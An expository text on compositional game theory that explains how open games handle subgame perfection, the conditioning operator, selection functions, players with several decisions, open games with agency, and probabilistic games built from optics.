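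A modeller can search for all the equilibria of a chain without listing every profile, provided that little information passes between neighbours. Suppose a chain has fifty firms, and each firm sees its supplier's price, either 2 or 5, before setting its own price at 2 or 5. Each firm then has four plans, so there are 4⁵⁰ profiles, about 10³⁰. The condition on information could hold if, for example, the payment between two neighbouring firms can take only ten values.

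The later firms matter to the earlier ones only through the price that reaches the later firms and the payment that would come back at each possible price. There are 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 such combinations at each link. Starting from the consumers, the modeller lists the combinations that can arise when all the later firms are in equilibrium. To add one more firm, the modeller tries both prices the firm could see, its four plans and the 100 possible payment functions, which makes at most 800 cases per firm and 40,000 for the whole chain.

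This works because only a few possible values connect each firm to the rest of the game. But in the game built from a logical formula, the component that evaluates the formula takes all the variables as input. With fifty variables, that input has 2⁵⁰ possible values, about a million billion, so splitting the game there doesn't reduce the computation.

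## Ruling out threats that would never be carried out

In one equilibrium of the producer and retailer game, the retailer's plan to buy nothing at price 5 keeps the price at 2. But if the price were 5, the retailer would give up a profit of 1 by refusing to buy, so a producer who thought this through would raise the price. Game theorists call such a plan a non-credible threat. A Nash equilibrium can depend on one because nobody has to carry out the threat as long as it works.

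The usual way to exclude these equilibria is subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. The textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* describes it as requiring rational choices at every point in the game tree, including points that play never reaches. Sequential composition doesn't impose this requirement, and adding it without breaking the laws of composition took several attempts.

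### What subgame perfection requires

A subgame consists of a node in a game tree and everything that can follow it. In Hedges's definition, a subgame that contains a node must also contain every node that the player moving there cannot tell apart from it, so anyone who moves inside a subgame knows that play is inside it. A strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

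The producer and retailer game has three subgames: the whole game, the retailer's decision after a price of 2, and the retailer's decision after a price of 5. All four Nash equilibria are equilibria of the whole game by definition, so the table shows whether the retailer's plan is also optimal after each price.

| Price set | Plan: τ(2), τ(5) | Profit at price 2 (best is 5) | Profit at price 5 (best is 1) | Subgame perfect? |
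|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 2, 1 | 5 | 1 | **yes** |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 5 | 0 | no |

Only one equilibrium remains. Two of the excluded profiles lead to the same outcome as the remaining one, a single unit sold at price 5. The last profile is the only one in which a bad plan changes the outcome.

In the version with two rival retailers, subgame perfection leaves two of the thirteen equilibria. Each retailer sees the price, so a subgame starts after each price, and the retailers' plans must be best replies to each other in each subgame. The producer then earns 4 from the low price and 5 from the high one, so it chooses the high price. The two remaining equilibria differ only in which retailer buys a unit at that price.

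### Where the composition rule misses the threat

The 2018 rule for H∘G tests H only at P_G(σ, x), the state that G actually produces, which is the price 2 in the low-price equilibrium. The rule uses the retailer's plan for price 5 only to calculate that this price would bring the producer 5 · 0 = 0. The producer's choice depends on that plan, but the rule never checks whether the retailer would want to follow it.

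In *subgame perfect equilibrium for open games*, a thread on a category theory forum, Piedeleu (2021) asked what sequential composition is for if it does not give subgame perfection, and suggested that the equilibria would be the same if the players moved simultaneously. That is true only if the retailer's simultaneous move is a whole plan, with a quantity for each price. If the retailer picks a single quantity without seeing the price, the only equilibrium is a price of 5 and one unit. The low-price equilibrium needs a retailer who can respond to the price, so the order of moves does matter. In the same thread, Hedges found it embarrassing that subgame perfection had turned out to be so difficult, but considered the problem "more or less solved now".

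### Testing the second component everywhere

The most direct repair is to change the composition rule. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2017), in *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*, use the equilibrium version of open games and define (σ, τ) to be an equilibrium of H∘G in the context (x, k) exactly when

σ ∈ E_G(x, k′) and τ ∈ E_H(P_G(σ′, x), k) for every σ′ in Σ_G.

The payoff function k′ is the same as before. Here σ′ is any strategy profile available to G's players, whether or not it is a good one. For the producer, σ′ can be either price, so the rule checks the retailer's plan at both 2 and 5. Only the price of 5 with the plan (2, 1) passes.

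An earlier version of the main paper by Ghani and colleagues also used this stricter rule. It correctly proved that the grouping of components in a row does not matter. It also stated that the rule and the Nash product ⊗ together form a symmetric monoidal category, leaving the proof as a straightforward exercise. The 2018 version tests H only at the state reached. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues kept the stricter rule and restated the theorem with it.

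The theorem fails because the stricter rule breaks the interchange law, as did the modified ∘ that Hedges tried in the thesis. The following example does not come from any of these papers, but it takes a few lines to check.

Two lines run side by side, and each has two stages.

| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| **Line one** | G₁: an idle step, just a plain wire | H₁: a player picks L or R and gets 1 for matching line two, otherwise 0 |
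| **Line two** | G₂: a player picks L or R and gets 1 for L, 0 for R | H₂: an idle step, just a plain wire |

The player in line one does not see what happens in line two, so each player's strategy is a single move.

Joining each line first gives (H₁∘G₁) ⊗ (H₂∘G₂). Within a line, the stricter rule adds no checks, because one of the two steps is idle. The product then tests each player's move with the other's held fixed. The player in line two picks L, and the player in line one matches it, so (L, L) is the only equilibrium.

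Now suppose the modeller first combines the two lines within each stage, which gives (H₁ ⊗ H₂)∘(G₁ ⊗ G₂). The stricter rule requires the second stage to be in equilibrium after every strategy of the first stage, and the first stage contains the player in line two. The move in line one must therefore be the best reply to both L and R. No move is, so the game has no equilibrium.

Under the interchange law, the two assemblies are the same game. This holds with the 2018 rule, which tests line one only against L, the move line two actually makes. In general, under the stricter rule, joining stage by stage can lose equilibria that joining line by line keeps, but cannot add any. No wire connects the two players in a string diagram, so the modeller can slide the first player's box left into stage one. Under the stricter rule, that would bring the lost equilibrium back.

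The stricter rule also gives the wrong answer by the standard of ordinary game theory. The player in line one cannot tell L from R, so the only subgame is the whole game, and (L, L) is subgame perfect. The stricter rule requires a good reply to each possible move in line two, even from a player who cannot respond to that move.

### The conditioning operator

The same paper by Ghani, Kupke and colleagues contains a second repair that leaves ∘ and ⊗ alone and changes individual components instead. For a set A and an open game H: (X, S) → (Y, R), the conditioning operator produces a new open game

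A→H: (A × X, S) → (A × Y, R).

Its parts are:

- **Strategy profiles:** functions f from A to Σ_H, so there is one profile of H for each a in A.
- **Play:** the game takes in (a, x) and puts out (a, P_H(f(a), x)). It passes a on unchanged.
- **Coplay:** it returns C_H(f(a), x, r).
- **Equilibrium:** f is in E((a, x), k) exactly when f(a′) ∈ E_H(x, k(a′, −)) for every a′ in A.

The actual value a does not appear on the right-hand side of the last line, so whatever happened earlier, the operator requires a good reply to everything that could have happened.

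To apply it to the retailer, a modeller takes A = {2, 5} and lets H be a decision that picks a quantity, with a wire beside it that carries the producer's payoff back. A strategy for A→H is a plan τ. The outside world supplies k(p, q), which contains the producer's income p·q and the retailer's profit from quantity q at price p. In equilibrium, τ(2) must be the quantity that gives the highest of the profits 0, 4 and 5, and τ(5) the quantity that gives the highest of 0, 1 and −1, so the only equilibrium plan is (2, 1).

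Joining the producer to this component with the ordinary rule gives subgame perfection. The ordinary rule tests A→H only at the price the producer sets, but testing this component at either price checks its plan at both. The producer then compares 4 with 5 and chooses a price of 5. The conditioned retailer has the same wires, plans and play as the copied decision from the chapter on sequential moves, where the price also passes forward with the quantity. But its plan must be optimal at both prices, rather than only at the observed price, as the copied decision requires.

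Since A→H is an open game, it obeys all the laws of composition, including interchange. The modeller also controls what each component can respond to. In the two-line example, the player in line one does not observe line two, so the modeller does not condition that player on line two's move, and (L, L) remains an equilibrium. If H contains several players, all of them can respond to a, as both retailers can respond to the price.

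Conditioning varies a but leaves H's own observation x fixed, so the price has to enter through A. If the modeller feeds it in as x instead, the operator tests the retailer only at the price that actually arrives and does not rule out the empty threat.

A similar problem can arise when the conditioned game is built from smaller components. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues state that conditioning a composite H∘G on A gives the same game as conditioning G and H separately and then joining them. This is true for their stricter rule but can fail for the 2018 rule. Suppose G's move is L after one value of a and R after the other. Conditioning the composite tests H once at L and once at R, whereas conditioning the parts separately tests both of H's replies at the move G makes after the actual a. The difference disappears if the modeller first conditions H on G's move as well, since H then has to reply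 well to both L and R in either case.

This also shows that the faulty rule does not damage the paper's main result, a construction of infinitely repeated games. In that construction, each round conditions the rest of the game on the moves just made, and the component has no other observation. Its equilibrium test is therefore the same at every state, so the stricter rule and the 2018 rule agree.

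### Working backwards with selection functions

Escardó and Oliva had a way of computing subgame perfect equilibria before open games existed. Their product of selection functions combines players who move in turn. It uses selection functions that return a single move instead of a set, so ε: (X → R) → X describes the first player and δ: (Y → R) → Y describes the second. Both players face one outcome function q: X × Y → R. The product computes

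b(x) = δ(q(x, −)) for every x in X,

a = ε(x ↦ q(x, b(x))),

and returns the play (a, b(a)).

The first line finds the second player's reply to every possible first move. The second line finds the first player's best move, given those replies. This is backward induction, except that any rule for choosing a move can replace argmax.

For the producer and retailer, an outcome is a pair of numbers, the producer's income and the retailer's profit. The producer's rule ε picks the price that gives the largest income, and the retailer's rule δ picks the quantity that gives the largest profit.

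The retailer's best quantities are b(2) = 2 and b(5) = 1. The producer then compares an income of 2 · 2 = 4 with an income of 5 · 1 = 5 and chooses a = 5.

The result is the play (5, 1), and the function b is the plan (2, 1). The threat to refuse never arises, because the calculation sets the reply to price 5 to whatever the retailer would want to do at that price.

The product is a selection function for pairs of moves, so a modeller can combine it with the selection functions of further players. Hedges highlights that this approach allows very short programs to compute subgame perfect equilibria, even for certain infinite games. It also greatly reduces the work in finite games. In the game with five players and more than two billion profiles, backward induction needs only one choice at each of the 31 points where a player might have to move.

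The rule for H∘G checks whether a proposed profile is an equilibrium, whereas the product of selection functions computes a single play without being given a profile. The product needs the complete outcome function q from the start, but an open game receives its payoffs from whatever comes next and can pass some back to earlier components. The product also requires every player to see all the earlier moves, so it cannot represent two retailers who choose simultaneously. Ghani and colleagues note that the equilibria in their 2018 paper satisfy a strictly weaker condition than Escardó and Oliva's optimal strategies, which are the subgame perfect equilibria when players maximise payoffs.

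Because δ returns only one move, the product can also miss equilibria when a player is indifferent. Suppose the high price is 6 instead of 5. Buying one unit then gives the retailer a profit of 0, the same as buying nothing. If δ breaks the tie by buying, the producer earns 6 at the high price and chooses it. If δ breaks the tie by refusing, the producer would earn 0 at the high price and so chooses a price of 2, which brings in 4. Refusing is now credible because it no longer lowers the retailer's profit, so both results are subgame perfect, but each version of δ finds only one of them.

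### Two solution concepts from one game

In ordinary game theory, an analyst writes down a game and then decides which kind of equilibrium to look for. With open games, the analyst makes that choice while building the game, because ∘ and ⊗ have Nash's test built in. Conditioning also has its test built in, so a modeller who wants to compare Nash and subgame perfect equilibria has to build two different games. In *Morphisms of open games*, Hedges obtains both kinds of equilibrium from a single game.

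The paper uses states to rule out such threats. A state of an open game G over a payoff function k is a strategy profile σ that is an equilibrium in the context (x, k) for every observation x. For the retailer selling to the original consumers, the only state is the plan (2, 1). Once the competitor from the earlier example opens nearby and revenues fall, the only state is (1, 0). The name comes from category theory, where a state is a map, or morphism, out of the empty game.

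The producer and retailer together observe nothing, so there is only one x to check. The states of the joined game are therefore its ordinary Nash equilibria, of which there are four. Generalised backward induction also builds states of the joined game from states of its parts. If τ is a state of H over k, and σ is a state of G over the payoff function k′ that results from τ, then (σ, τ) is a state of H∘G. This method gives only the price of 5 with the plan (2, 1). The other three equilibria are states of the joined game, but their plans are not states of the retailer.

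Hedges calls a state that comes from states of the parts separable, and proves a theorem for games in which n players move in turn and each sees all the earlier moves. If the modeller builds such a game one stage at a time, then

- the states of the whole game correspond to its pure Nash equilibria, and
- the separable states correspond to its subgame perfect equilibria.

An earlier, stricter definition in Hedges's thesis required a component to have, for every payoff function k, a profile that is in equilibrium after every observation. A decision with finitely many moves always meets this requirement, but a product of two decisions may not, because k could be the payoff table of matching pennies. Fixing k avoids the problem, and Hedges presents states as a compromise between usefulness to game theorists and compositionality.

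The paper's worked example is a textbook market entry game. A firm can stay out of a market, which gives it 0 and the firm already there 2. If it enters, the two firms simultaneously choose whether to fight, for instance by selling at a loss, or to accommodate each other. The table gives the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant fights** | −3, −1 | 1, −2 |
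| **Entrant accommodates** | −2, −1 | 3, 1 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the firm enters and both players accommodate. In the other two, the firm stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, and they differ only in what the firm would have done after entering. But if the firm entered and accommodated, the incumbent would get −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating.

Hedges models what follows the entrant's first choice as an external choice between two components. One has no players and gives the entrant 0, and the other is the simultaneous game in the table. A state of an external choice consists of a state of each alternative. The simultaneous game has one equilibrium, where both firms accommodate and the entrant gets 3. The entrant's first decision is then between 0 and 3, so the only separable state is entry followed by accommodation. The two equilibria with threats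 are states of the whole game but are not separable.

Hedges considers the conditioning operator similar in practice to states. States are said to have the advantage of keeping the description of a game separate from its analysis, but they require far more mathematical machinery. Since states do not alter ∘ or ⊗, the interchange law still holds.

Which states are separable, however, depends on where the modeller divides the game. If the example with two lines is divided into its two stages, (L, L) has no decomposition, because no move by the player in line one is good against both L and R, even though (L, L) is subgame perfect in the ordinary sense. To get the usual answer, the modeller has to treat the two stages as one block and divide a game only at points where everyone who moves later knows what has happened. Hedges's theorem covers games in which every stage ends at such a point.

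## Players who move more than once

The entrant in the market entry game makes two decisions, whether to enter and then whether to fight. Ghani and colleagues' original open games cannot represent that both belong to the same firm, because ∘ and ⊗ check each decision separately for profitable deviations. The entrant is therefore modelled as two players who have the same interests but cannot coordinate.

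### One person, two switches

Suppose one person sets two switches, each to H or L. The person gets 2 if both are at H, 1 if both are at L, and 0 if they differ. If the modeller treats this as one decision with four moves, argmax returns only (H, H).

The modeller could also use a separate decision for each switch, join them with ⊗, and send the person's payoff to both. The Nash product then tests each switch with the other held fixed.

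| Profile | Payoff | After moving only switch one | After moving only switch two | Two decisions | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (H, H) | 2 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |
| (H, L) | 0 | 1 | 2 | fails | fails |
| (L, H) | 0 | 2 | 1 | fails | fails |
| (L, L) | 1 | 0 | 0 | **passes** | **fails** |

At (L, L), moving either switch alone loses the payoff of 1, so both decisions pass the equilibrium check. But the person would move both switches and get 2. The two-decision model is right for two people with a common interest who choose separately, but wrong for one person.

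Splitting a player into separate decisions can add equilibria but cannot remove any, as long as each decision receives the player's full payoff. If the player cannot gain by changing any combination of decisions, they cannot gain by changing just one. Game theorists call the split model the agent normal form.

If each decision receives only part of the payoff, the split model can miss the right answer. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of the prisoner's dilemma, where a single agent who maximises the sum of the two payoffs picks (C, C) but separate decisions end at (D, D). Sending the sum to both decisions would fix this, because C then gives the higher total whatever the other decision is. A shared payoff is not enough for the switches, because the person gains only by changing both at once.

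Merging the two switches into one decision solves the problem in this example, but not for a buyer who makes an offer, hears the seller's reply and then decides whether to sign. A single component for the buyer would have to come both before and after the seller. The modeller needs to keep the buyer's two decisions in different places and still treat them as one player's.

### Strategies as an input

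Open games with agency, which Capucci and colleagues helped to develop, do this with the two extra wires, one carrying a strategy in and one carrying a reward out. Besides the usual sets X, S, Y and R, these games have a set Σ of strategy profiles and a set W of rewards. The papers write these two sets as Ω and ℧, and Capucci and colleagues pronounce ℧ "coméga".

An open game with agency from (X, S) to (Y, R) has two parts:

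- **An arena**, which is a lens from (Σ × X, W × S) to (Y, R). Its forward function is the play function P(σ, x). Its backward function takes σ, x and a utility r, and returns a reward U(σ, x, r) in W together with a coutility C(σ, x, r) in S.
- **A selection function** ε, which takes any function from Σ to W and returns the strategy profiles that count as good.

A lens with such an extra input is a parametrised lens. In a context (x, k), each strategy profile leads to a reward

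K(σ) = U(σ, x, k(P(σ, x))),

and σ is an equilibrium exactly when σ ∈ ε(K). The function K covers every profile in Σ, so ε can compare σ with profiles that differ from it in several places at once.

For an ordinary decision, Σ is the set of functions from X to Y, W is the set of real numbers, and U passes the utility on as the reward. Then K(σ) = k(σ(x)), and argmax gives the same condition as before, that σ(x) must maximise k.

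Joining two arenas pairs their strategy sets into Σ_G × Σ_H and their reward sets into W_G × W_H. If the arenas belong to different players, the Nash product combines the players' selection functions. If they belong to the same player, the modeller groups the two pairs of wires into one, then attaches a single selection function.

For the two switches, the joined arena takes a pair (a, b) and returns two copies of the payoff q(a, b). The two ways of finishing the model are:

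- **Two players.** The selection function is argmax ⊗ argmax, which accepts (H, H) and (L, L).
- **One player.** A lens on the extra wires passes (a, b) down unchanged and adds the two rewards on the way back. The player then faces K(a, b) = 2q(a, b), which is 4 at (H, H), 2 at (L, L) and 0 elsewhere. The selection function is a single argmax, which accepts only (H, H).

Doubling every payoff leaves the ranking unchanged. The lens that adds the payoffs could be part of the player instead of the arena. The player's rule would then take two payoffs and add them. Capucci and colleagues show that both descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma have the same solution.

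Replacing the lens changes what the player can do. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* includes a "clone" lens, which copies one move to both decisions. Suppose the payoff for (H, L) rises from 0 to 3. A player who controls the switches separately picks (H, L), but a player with the clone lens can choose only between (H, H) and (L, L), and picks (H, H). The clone lens is the right model for someone who cannot tell which switch they are setting.

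Neural networks can also copy one input to two places, and Capucci and colleagues describe them with the same kind of lens. The extra input is the network's adjustable weights, and the reward wire carries the proposed changes to those weights during training. A network that uses one set of weights twice copies the weights going forward and adds together the proposed changes coming back. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) extends the approach to dynamic programming and learning by trial and error.

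Every open game with agency gives an ordinary open game with the same Σ, P and C, whose equilibria in each context are the profiles in ε(K). Some ordinary open games do not arise this way. For example, an ordinary open game can have playing L as its only strategy and k(L) ≥ k(R) as its equilibrium condition. No game with agency matches it, because K contains only the rewards of strategies in Σ, and none of them plays R. To compare L with R in a game with agency, the modeller has to give the player both moves.

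### Grouping before judging

*Translating Extensive Form Games* makes the set of players explicit. Each player has their own strategies and rewards, and a function assigns each decision to a player. Joining two components that each have players 1 and 2 at first gives four players. The modeller then applies this function to reduce them to two, an operation called regrouping.

A modeller first joins the arenas, then regroups the players, and chooses selection functions last. Suppose two finished components each contain a decision by the same bank, with an argmax already attached. The modeller has to remove both argmaxes, group the decisions and attach a new argmax to the group. Combining the two original argmaxes would give the Nash product, which treats the bank as two players. The translation paper leaves open how a rule such as argmax could transfer to the grouped player automatically.

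*Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (Capucci, 2023) shows what information is lost when the player is split. In the study of storytelling, "diegetic" describes things that exist inside the story. Capucci objects that in open games with agency, players compare alternatives outside the arena, in ε, although the theory is supposed to describe the whole interaction. In Capucci's version, components send back entire payoff functions instead of single payoffs. If a component receives a function u on its outputs, it returns x ↦ u(P(σ, x)) to earlier components and σ ↦ u(P(σ, x)) to its player. The play function therefore determines what is sent back, so nobody has to write a coplay function by hand.

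If the modeller treats the two switches as one component, the player receives the full payoff table q, with four entries. If the modeller treats them as two, then at (L, L) each decision receives the function that sends H to 0 and L to 1. Together these functions cover (L, L), (H, L) and (L, H), but they omit the better option, q(H, H) = 2.

An operation that Capucci calls the Nashator reduces the full table to these functions. It can always split a coalition into separate players. No standard operation merges separate players into a coalition, because a coalition has to agree on how to divide its payoffs. One person with two switches has no payoffs to divide with anyone else, but the modeller still has to state that the same person controls both.

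Players in this version turn the functions they receive into sets of preferred strategies, and Capucci proves that the fixed points are the Nash equilibria. The simple form of the theory fixes one set of payoffs for all games, so every component must carry every player's payoffs, and players can see each other's. Capucci admits that this defeats the point of compositionality, and points to a more general version in which the payoff set can vary.

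### Translating a game tree

In a game tree, the same player often owns several nodes, which can change the equilibria. *Translating Extensive Form Games* shows this with two trees. In the first, three players make one decision each, and everyone choosing L is a Nash equilibrium. In the second, one player makes both the first and last moves, and the corresponding profile is not a Nash equilibrium because that player can gain by switching both moves to R.

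A small change to the market entry game has a similar effect. Suppose an entrant who fights an accommodating incumbent now loses 1 instead of gaining 1. The other payoffs stay the same, so the entrant still gets 3 if both accommodate and 0 for staying out.

| Entry decision | Entrant's plan after entry | Incumbent's plan | Entrant as two players | Entrant as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enter | accommodate | accommodate | equilibrium | equilibrium |
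| stay out | accommodate | fight | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| stay out | fight | fight | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| stay out | fight | accommodate | **equilibrium** | **not an equilibrium** |

In the last row, the entrant stays out because it would lose 1 if it entered and followed its own plan to fight. The entry decision is evaluated with that plan held fixed, and the plan is never tested because nobody enters. A single player making both decisions would change both and earn 3.

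The translation avoids this problem by turning every node into a decision followed by an external choice, then assigning all nodes with the same owner to one player. A strategy for this player is a move at every node they own, including nodes that their own earlier moves rule out. The clone lens handles nodes that a player cannot tell apart. Each player gets an argmax over their own strategies, and the Nash product combines these. External choices make later moves depend on history, so if the entrant stays out, the second decision never arises.

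Each decision copies the payoffs it receives, keeping one copy as a reward and sending the other to earlier decisions. When the translation regroups the decisions by player, it keeps only one copy for each player. Adding the copies would be a mistake here, because branches can contain different numbers of a player's nodes. Suppose the entrant gets 2 by staying out and 1.5 by entering. Entering would produce two copies that add up to 3, so the entrant would appear to prefer the worse option.

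The incumbent in the table cannot see whether the entrant is fighting, so its two nodes form an information set. The clone lens correctly gives the incumbent two plans, instead of the four it would have without the lens.

Hedges's thesis already had an eight-page proof that a translation can preserve the Nash equilibria of trees in which players see all earlier moves. The 2021 paper shortens the proof and extends it to trees with hidden moves.

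The translation covers only finite trees in which every node belongs to a player, so it excludes chance moves such as dice rolls and card shuffles. Players use pure strategies. The alternatives in an external choice can differ in their moves and coutilities but must share one set of utilities. The paper leaves infinite trees and subgame perfection to future work. Without subgame perfection, the translated game keeps both equilibria in which the incumbent threatens to fight.

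Players can also jointly choose which game to play, through an operator called internal choice. They then need a strategy only for the game they pick. The operator does not specify who picks, so the modeller must add a rule, such as a majority vote with a penalty if there is no majority.

### Trees with the available moves built in

Escardó and Oliva build history into the type of the game, which is a tree. A tree is either empty or consists of a set of moves and a further tree for each move. In tic-tac-toe, the root has nine moves, each of the next nodes has eight, and a branch ends when a player wins or the board is full. Every path through the tree is therefore a legal play.

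Each node also has a quantifier, a rule that takes a payoff function and returns the preferred outcome, such as the function's maximum or minimum. Tic-tac-toe, with outcomes −1, 0 and 1, alternates between min and max. Swapping them gives a version in which players try to avoid three in a row. Both versions end in a draw under optimal play.

The theory describes a game using nodes with goals instead of players. For example, when one person places eight queens on a chessboard so that no queen can capture another, the theory treats this as a game with eight stages. Every node uses the same quantifier, which is true when some move leads to success.

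Splitting the person into separate players causes no problem here because Escardó and Oliva's optimal strategies satisfy a generalised form of subgame perfection. Suppose the person sees switch one before setting switch two. The best setting for switch two is then H after H, which gives 2, and L after L, which gives 1. The person should therefore set switch one to H, which eliminates the bad equilibrium. But this works only when every choice is made with knowledge of the whole history, so it does not cover a person who sets switch two without seeing switch one, or an incumbent who does not know whether the entrant is fighting.

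The theory of open games would need richer types to include such trees directly. Atkey and colleagues take a small step toward this by letting a payoff's type depend on the move. A retailer could then receive money after one kind of contract and goods after another, although the set of possible moves would still be fixed. They present this mainly to show that their method makes new variants easy to construct, and not necessarily as the right way to model history.

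Before their paper, anyone who changed the definition of an open game had to prove again that the laws of composition held. According to Atkey and colleagues, the effort had deterred the researchers who worked on repeated games from trying other definitions. Their method builds an open game in three stages:

1. Choose the structure that carries moves forwards and payoffs backwards, usually lenses.
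2. Attach a test for equilibrium in each context.
3. Index the result by a set of strategies.

For each stage, a general theorem guarantees the laws for ∘ and ⊗ once the modeller has checked a few conditions on the new ingredient. In the basic version, one condition is that a pair of observations can be split into its two halves, because ⊗ gives each component only its own observation. Atkey and colleagues swap stages 2 and 3 to recover the version with best-response relations. Another variant makes the strategy an input, as open games with agency do, so strategies no longer have to form a set.

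### When the simpler version is enough

Atkey and colleagues conclude that each kind of open game has advantages in some circumstances, and that choosing among them will take modelling experience. Ghani's 2025 work on approximate equilibria still uses plain selection functions and open games without explicit players.

The original version is enough when each player makes one decision, as in all the producer and retailer examples. It is also enough in three situations where a player makes several:

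- **Nothing happens between the decisions.** The modeller can merge them into one decision whose moves are combinations, as with the two switches.
- **The decisions do not affect each other's payoffs.** If a firm's choices in two unrelated markets earn separate profits, the best combination consists of the best choice in each.
- **Every decision sees all earlier moves, and the modeller wants subgame perfection.** The modeller can send the player's total payoff to each decision and use the conditioning operator. In a finite game, a plan that no single change can improve at any point is then also safe against combined changes. Game theorists call this the one-shot deviation principle. In the modified market entry game, it removes the entrant's fear of its own plan.

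Outside these cases, the modeller should group the player's decisions, especially if the player makes one without observing another or if the aim is to find all the Nash equilibria.

Grouping decisions under one player makes a profile take more computation to check. With twenty switches, separate decisions need twenty comparisons, while a single player controlling all of them needs 1,048,575. When every decision receives the full payoff, splitting never removes an equilibrium, so a modeller can use the split model to discard most profiles quickly and run the full comparison only on those that remain.

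## Chance, mixed strategies and private information

All the components so far have been deterministic, so a strategy profile always leads to one outcome. Many situations do not fit this description. A firm may face uncertain demand or a lawsuit. A player may want to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies. One side may know something the other doesn't, as when a dealer knows whether a used car is any good, or a retailer sees its own wholesale price but not its rival's.

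Bolt and colleagues extend open games to chance, mixed strategies and private information at once, in a paper published in final form in 2023. The work began as a doctoral project. In *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory*, Bolt (2019) recalls expecting to modify the types of open games only slightly, but needing about six months to find a first definition that worked.

### Matching pennies with random play

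A mixed strategy lets a player assign probabilities to moves instead of choosing a single move. In matching pennies, suppose the first player gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the second player shows side A with probability b, the first player has an expected payoff of b from showing A and 1 − b from showing B.

| Second player's probability of A | First player's best reply |
|---|---|
| above 1/2 | always A |
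| exactly 1/2 | any probabilities |
| below 1/2 | always B |

The second player wants the opposite. If the first player shows A more than half the time, the second player always shows B, and the first player should then switch to B. The same reasoning rules out showing A less than half the time. So in equilibrium the first player shows A exactly half the time, and is willing to do that only if the second player does the same. This is the game's only equilibrium. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2020) derives it by combining two one-player open games. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

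The Nash product needs little change to handle mixed strategies. Each player maximises expected payoff, with the other player's probabilities held fixed. Problems arise when modellers try to make the components themselves random.

### Why random functions make bad lenses

Write Dist(Y) for the set of probability distributions on Y that give positive probability to finitely many elements. The obvious way to add chance is to keep lenses and let both functions return distributions:

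v: X → Dist(Y) and u: X × R → Dist(S).

The rule for joining lenses fails when v is random. To pass a value q backwards, the rule computes u(x, u′(v(x), q)), which applies v a second time to find out which y occurred. The second application may give a different y.

A small example with no players shows the consequence. One component flips a fair coin and outputs the face. A checker passes the face on unchanged and, when a face comes back, returns 1 if the two faces match and 0 otherwise. A counit sends the face straight back, so the checker compares the face with itself and should always return 1.

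- **Checker and counit joined first.** The result is a component that takes in a face and returns 1. Attaching the coin flip still gives 1.
- **Coin flip and checker joined first.** When a face comes back, the joined component flips the coin again and compares the new face with the returned one. They agree half the time, so attaching the counit gives 1 with probability 1/2.

Grouping therefore matters, but a string diagram can stand for one game only if it doesn't. Bolt and colleagues trace the failure to copying. Flipping a coin once and writing the face down twice always gives two equal faces, while the faces from two separate flips agree only half the time. For a deterministic function, running it once and copying the answer gives the same result as running it twice. The proof that lenses can be grouped freely relies on this property, which only deterministic functions have.

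The same fault would affect a retailer who randomises between one and two units at price 2. The play function might output two units for the consumers while the coplay function, which samples the quantity again, computes the supplier's payment for one.

### A memory shared by both directions

The repair is to record what happened on the way forwards. Bolt and colleagues take it from Mitchell Riley's work on optics, which generalise lenses. An optic from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of

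- a set A, which serves as a memory,
- a forward function v: X → Dist(A × Y), and
- a backward function u: A × R → Dist(S).

The forward function draws a pair (a, y), outputs y and stores a. The backward function uses a and does not need x or v. To compose two optics, the modeller keeps both stored values, a and a′. The first forward function turns x into (a, y), and the second turns y into (a′, z). On the way back, the second backward function uses a′ and q to produce r, and the first uses a and r to produce s, without repeating any random draw.

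In the coin example, joining the coin flip to the checker now gives a component that stores the face it outputs. When a face returns, the component compares it with the stored one, so both groupings give 1.

Modellers can choose what the memory stores. The randomising retailer could store the price and the quantity and multiply them later, or calculate the bill first and store that. Bolt and colleagues treat two descriptions as the same optic if moving a calculation from one side of the memory to the other turns one into the other. When nothing is random, storing x is always enough, and optics are the same as ordinary lenses.

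### Contexts that keep correlations

A second problem remains even with optics. The natural random version of a context (x, k), a distribution over observations together with a random payoff function, loses information when three components play side by side.

Suppose two players, H and K, each hold a hidden coin. The coins always show the same face, and that face is heads half the time. Both players reveal their coins. A third player, G, sees neither coin, bets on whether the faces will match or differ, and gets a payoff of 1 if the bet is right.

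In G ⊗ (H ⊗ K), the modeller treats H and K as one block that observes a pair of coins. The coins match, so a bet on a match wins with probability 1. In (G ⊗ H) ⊗ K, the modeller first finds a context for G ⊗ H, which moves K's coin into the payoff function and keeps only its separate distribution, half heads and half tails. The next step does the same with H's coin. The two coins are then independent, and the bet wins with probability 1/2. So G has to bet on a match under the first grouping but can make either bet under the second.

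The separate distributions do not contain the fact that the coins agree. Bolt and colleagues therefore define a context for a component with observations X, moves Y and utilities R as

- a set Θ of hidden states, which the component does not observe,
- a joint distribution p on Θ × X, and
- a payoff function k: Θ × Y → Dist(R).

For G, Θ contains the pairs of faces, and p gives probability 1/2 to two heads and 1/2 to two tails. Under either grouping, Θ includes the other players' coins together, so the bet on a match always wins.

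A context now has the same shape as an optic. One half outputs an observation and stores θ, and the other half uses θ and the component's move to produce a utility. Bolt credits a conversation with Guillaume Boisseau for leading to this definition. With it, Bolt and colleagues prove that ∘ and ⊗ obey the same laws as before, including interchange.

### An agent who updates beliefs

The basic decision becomes a Bayesian agent of type (X, 1) → (Y, ℝ). Its strategies are functions σ: X → Dist(Y), so the agent can randomise differently after each observation. In a context (Θ, p, k), the agent first works out how likely each hidden state is, given the observation x:

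p(θ | x) = p(θ, x) / Σ p(θ′, x), with the sum taken over all θ′ in Θ.

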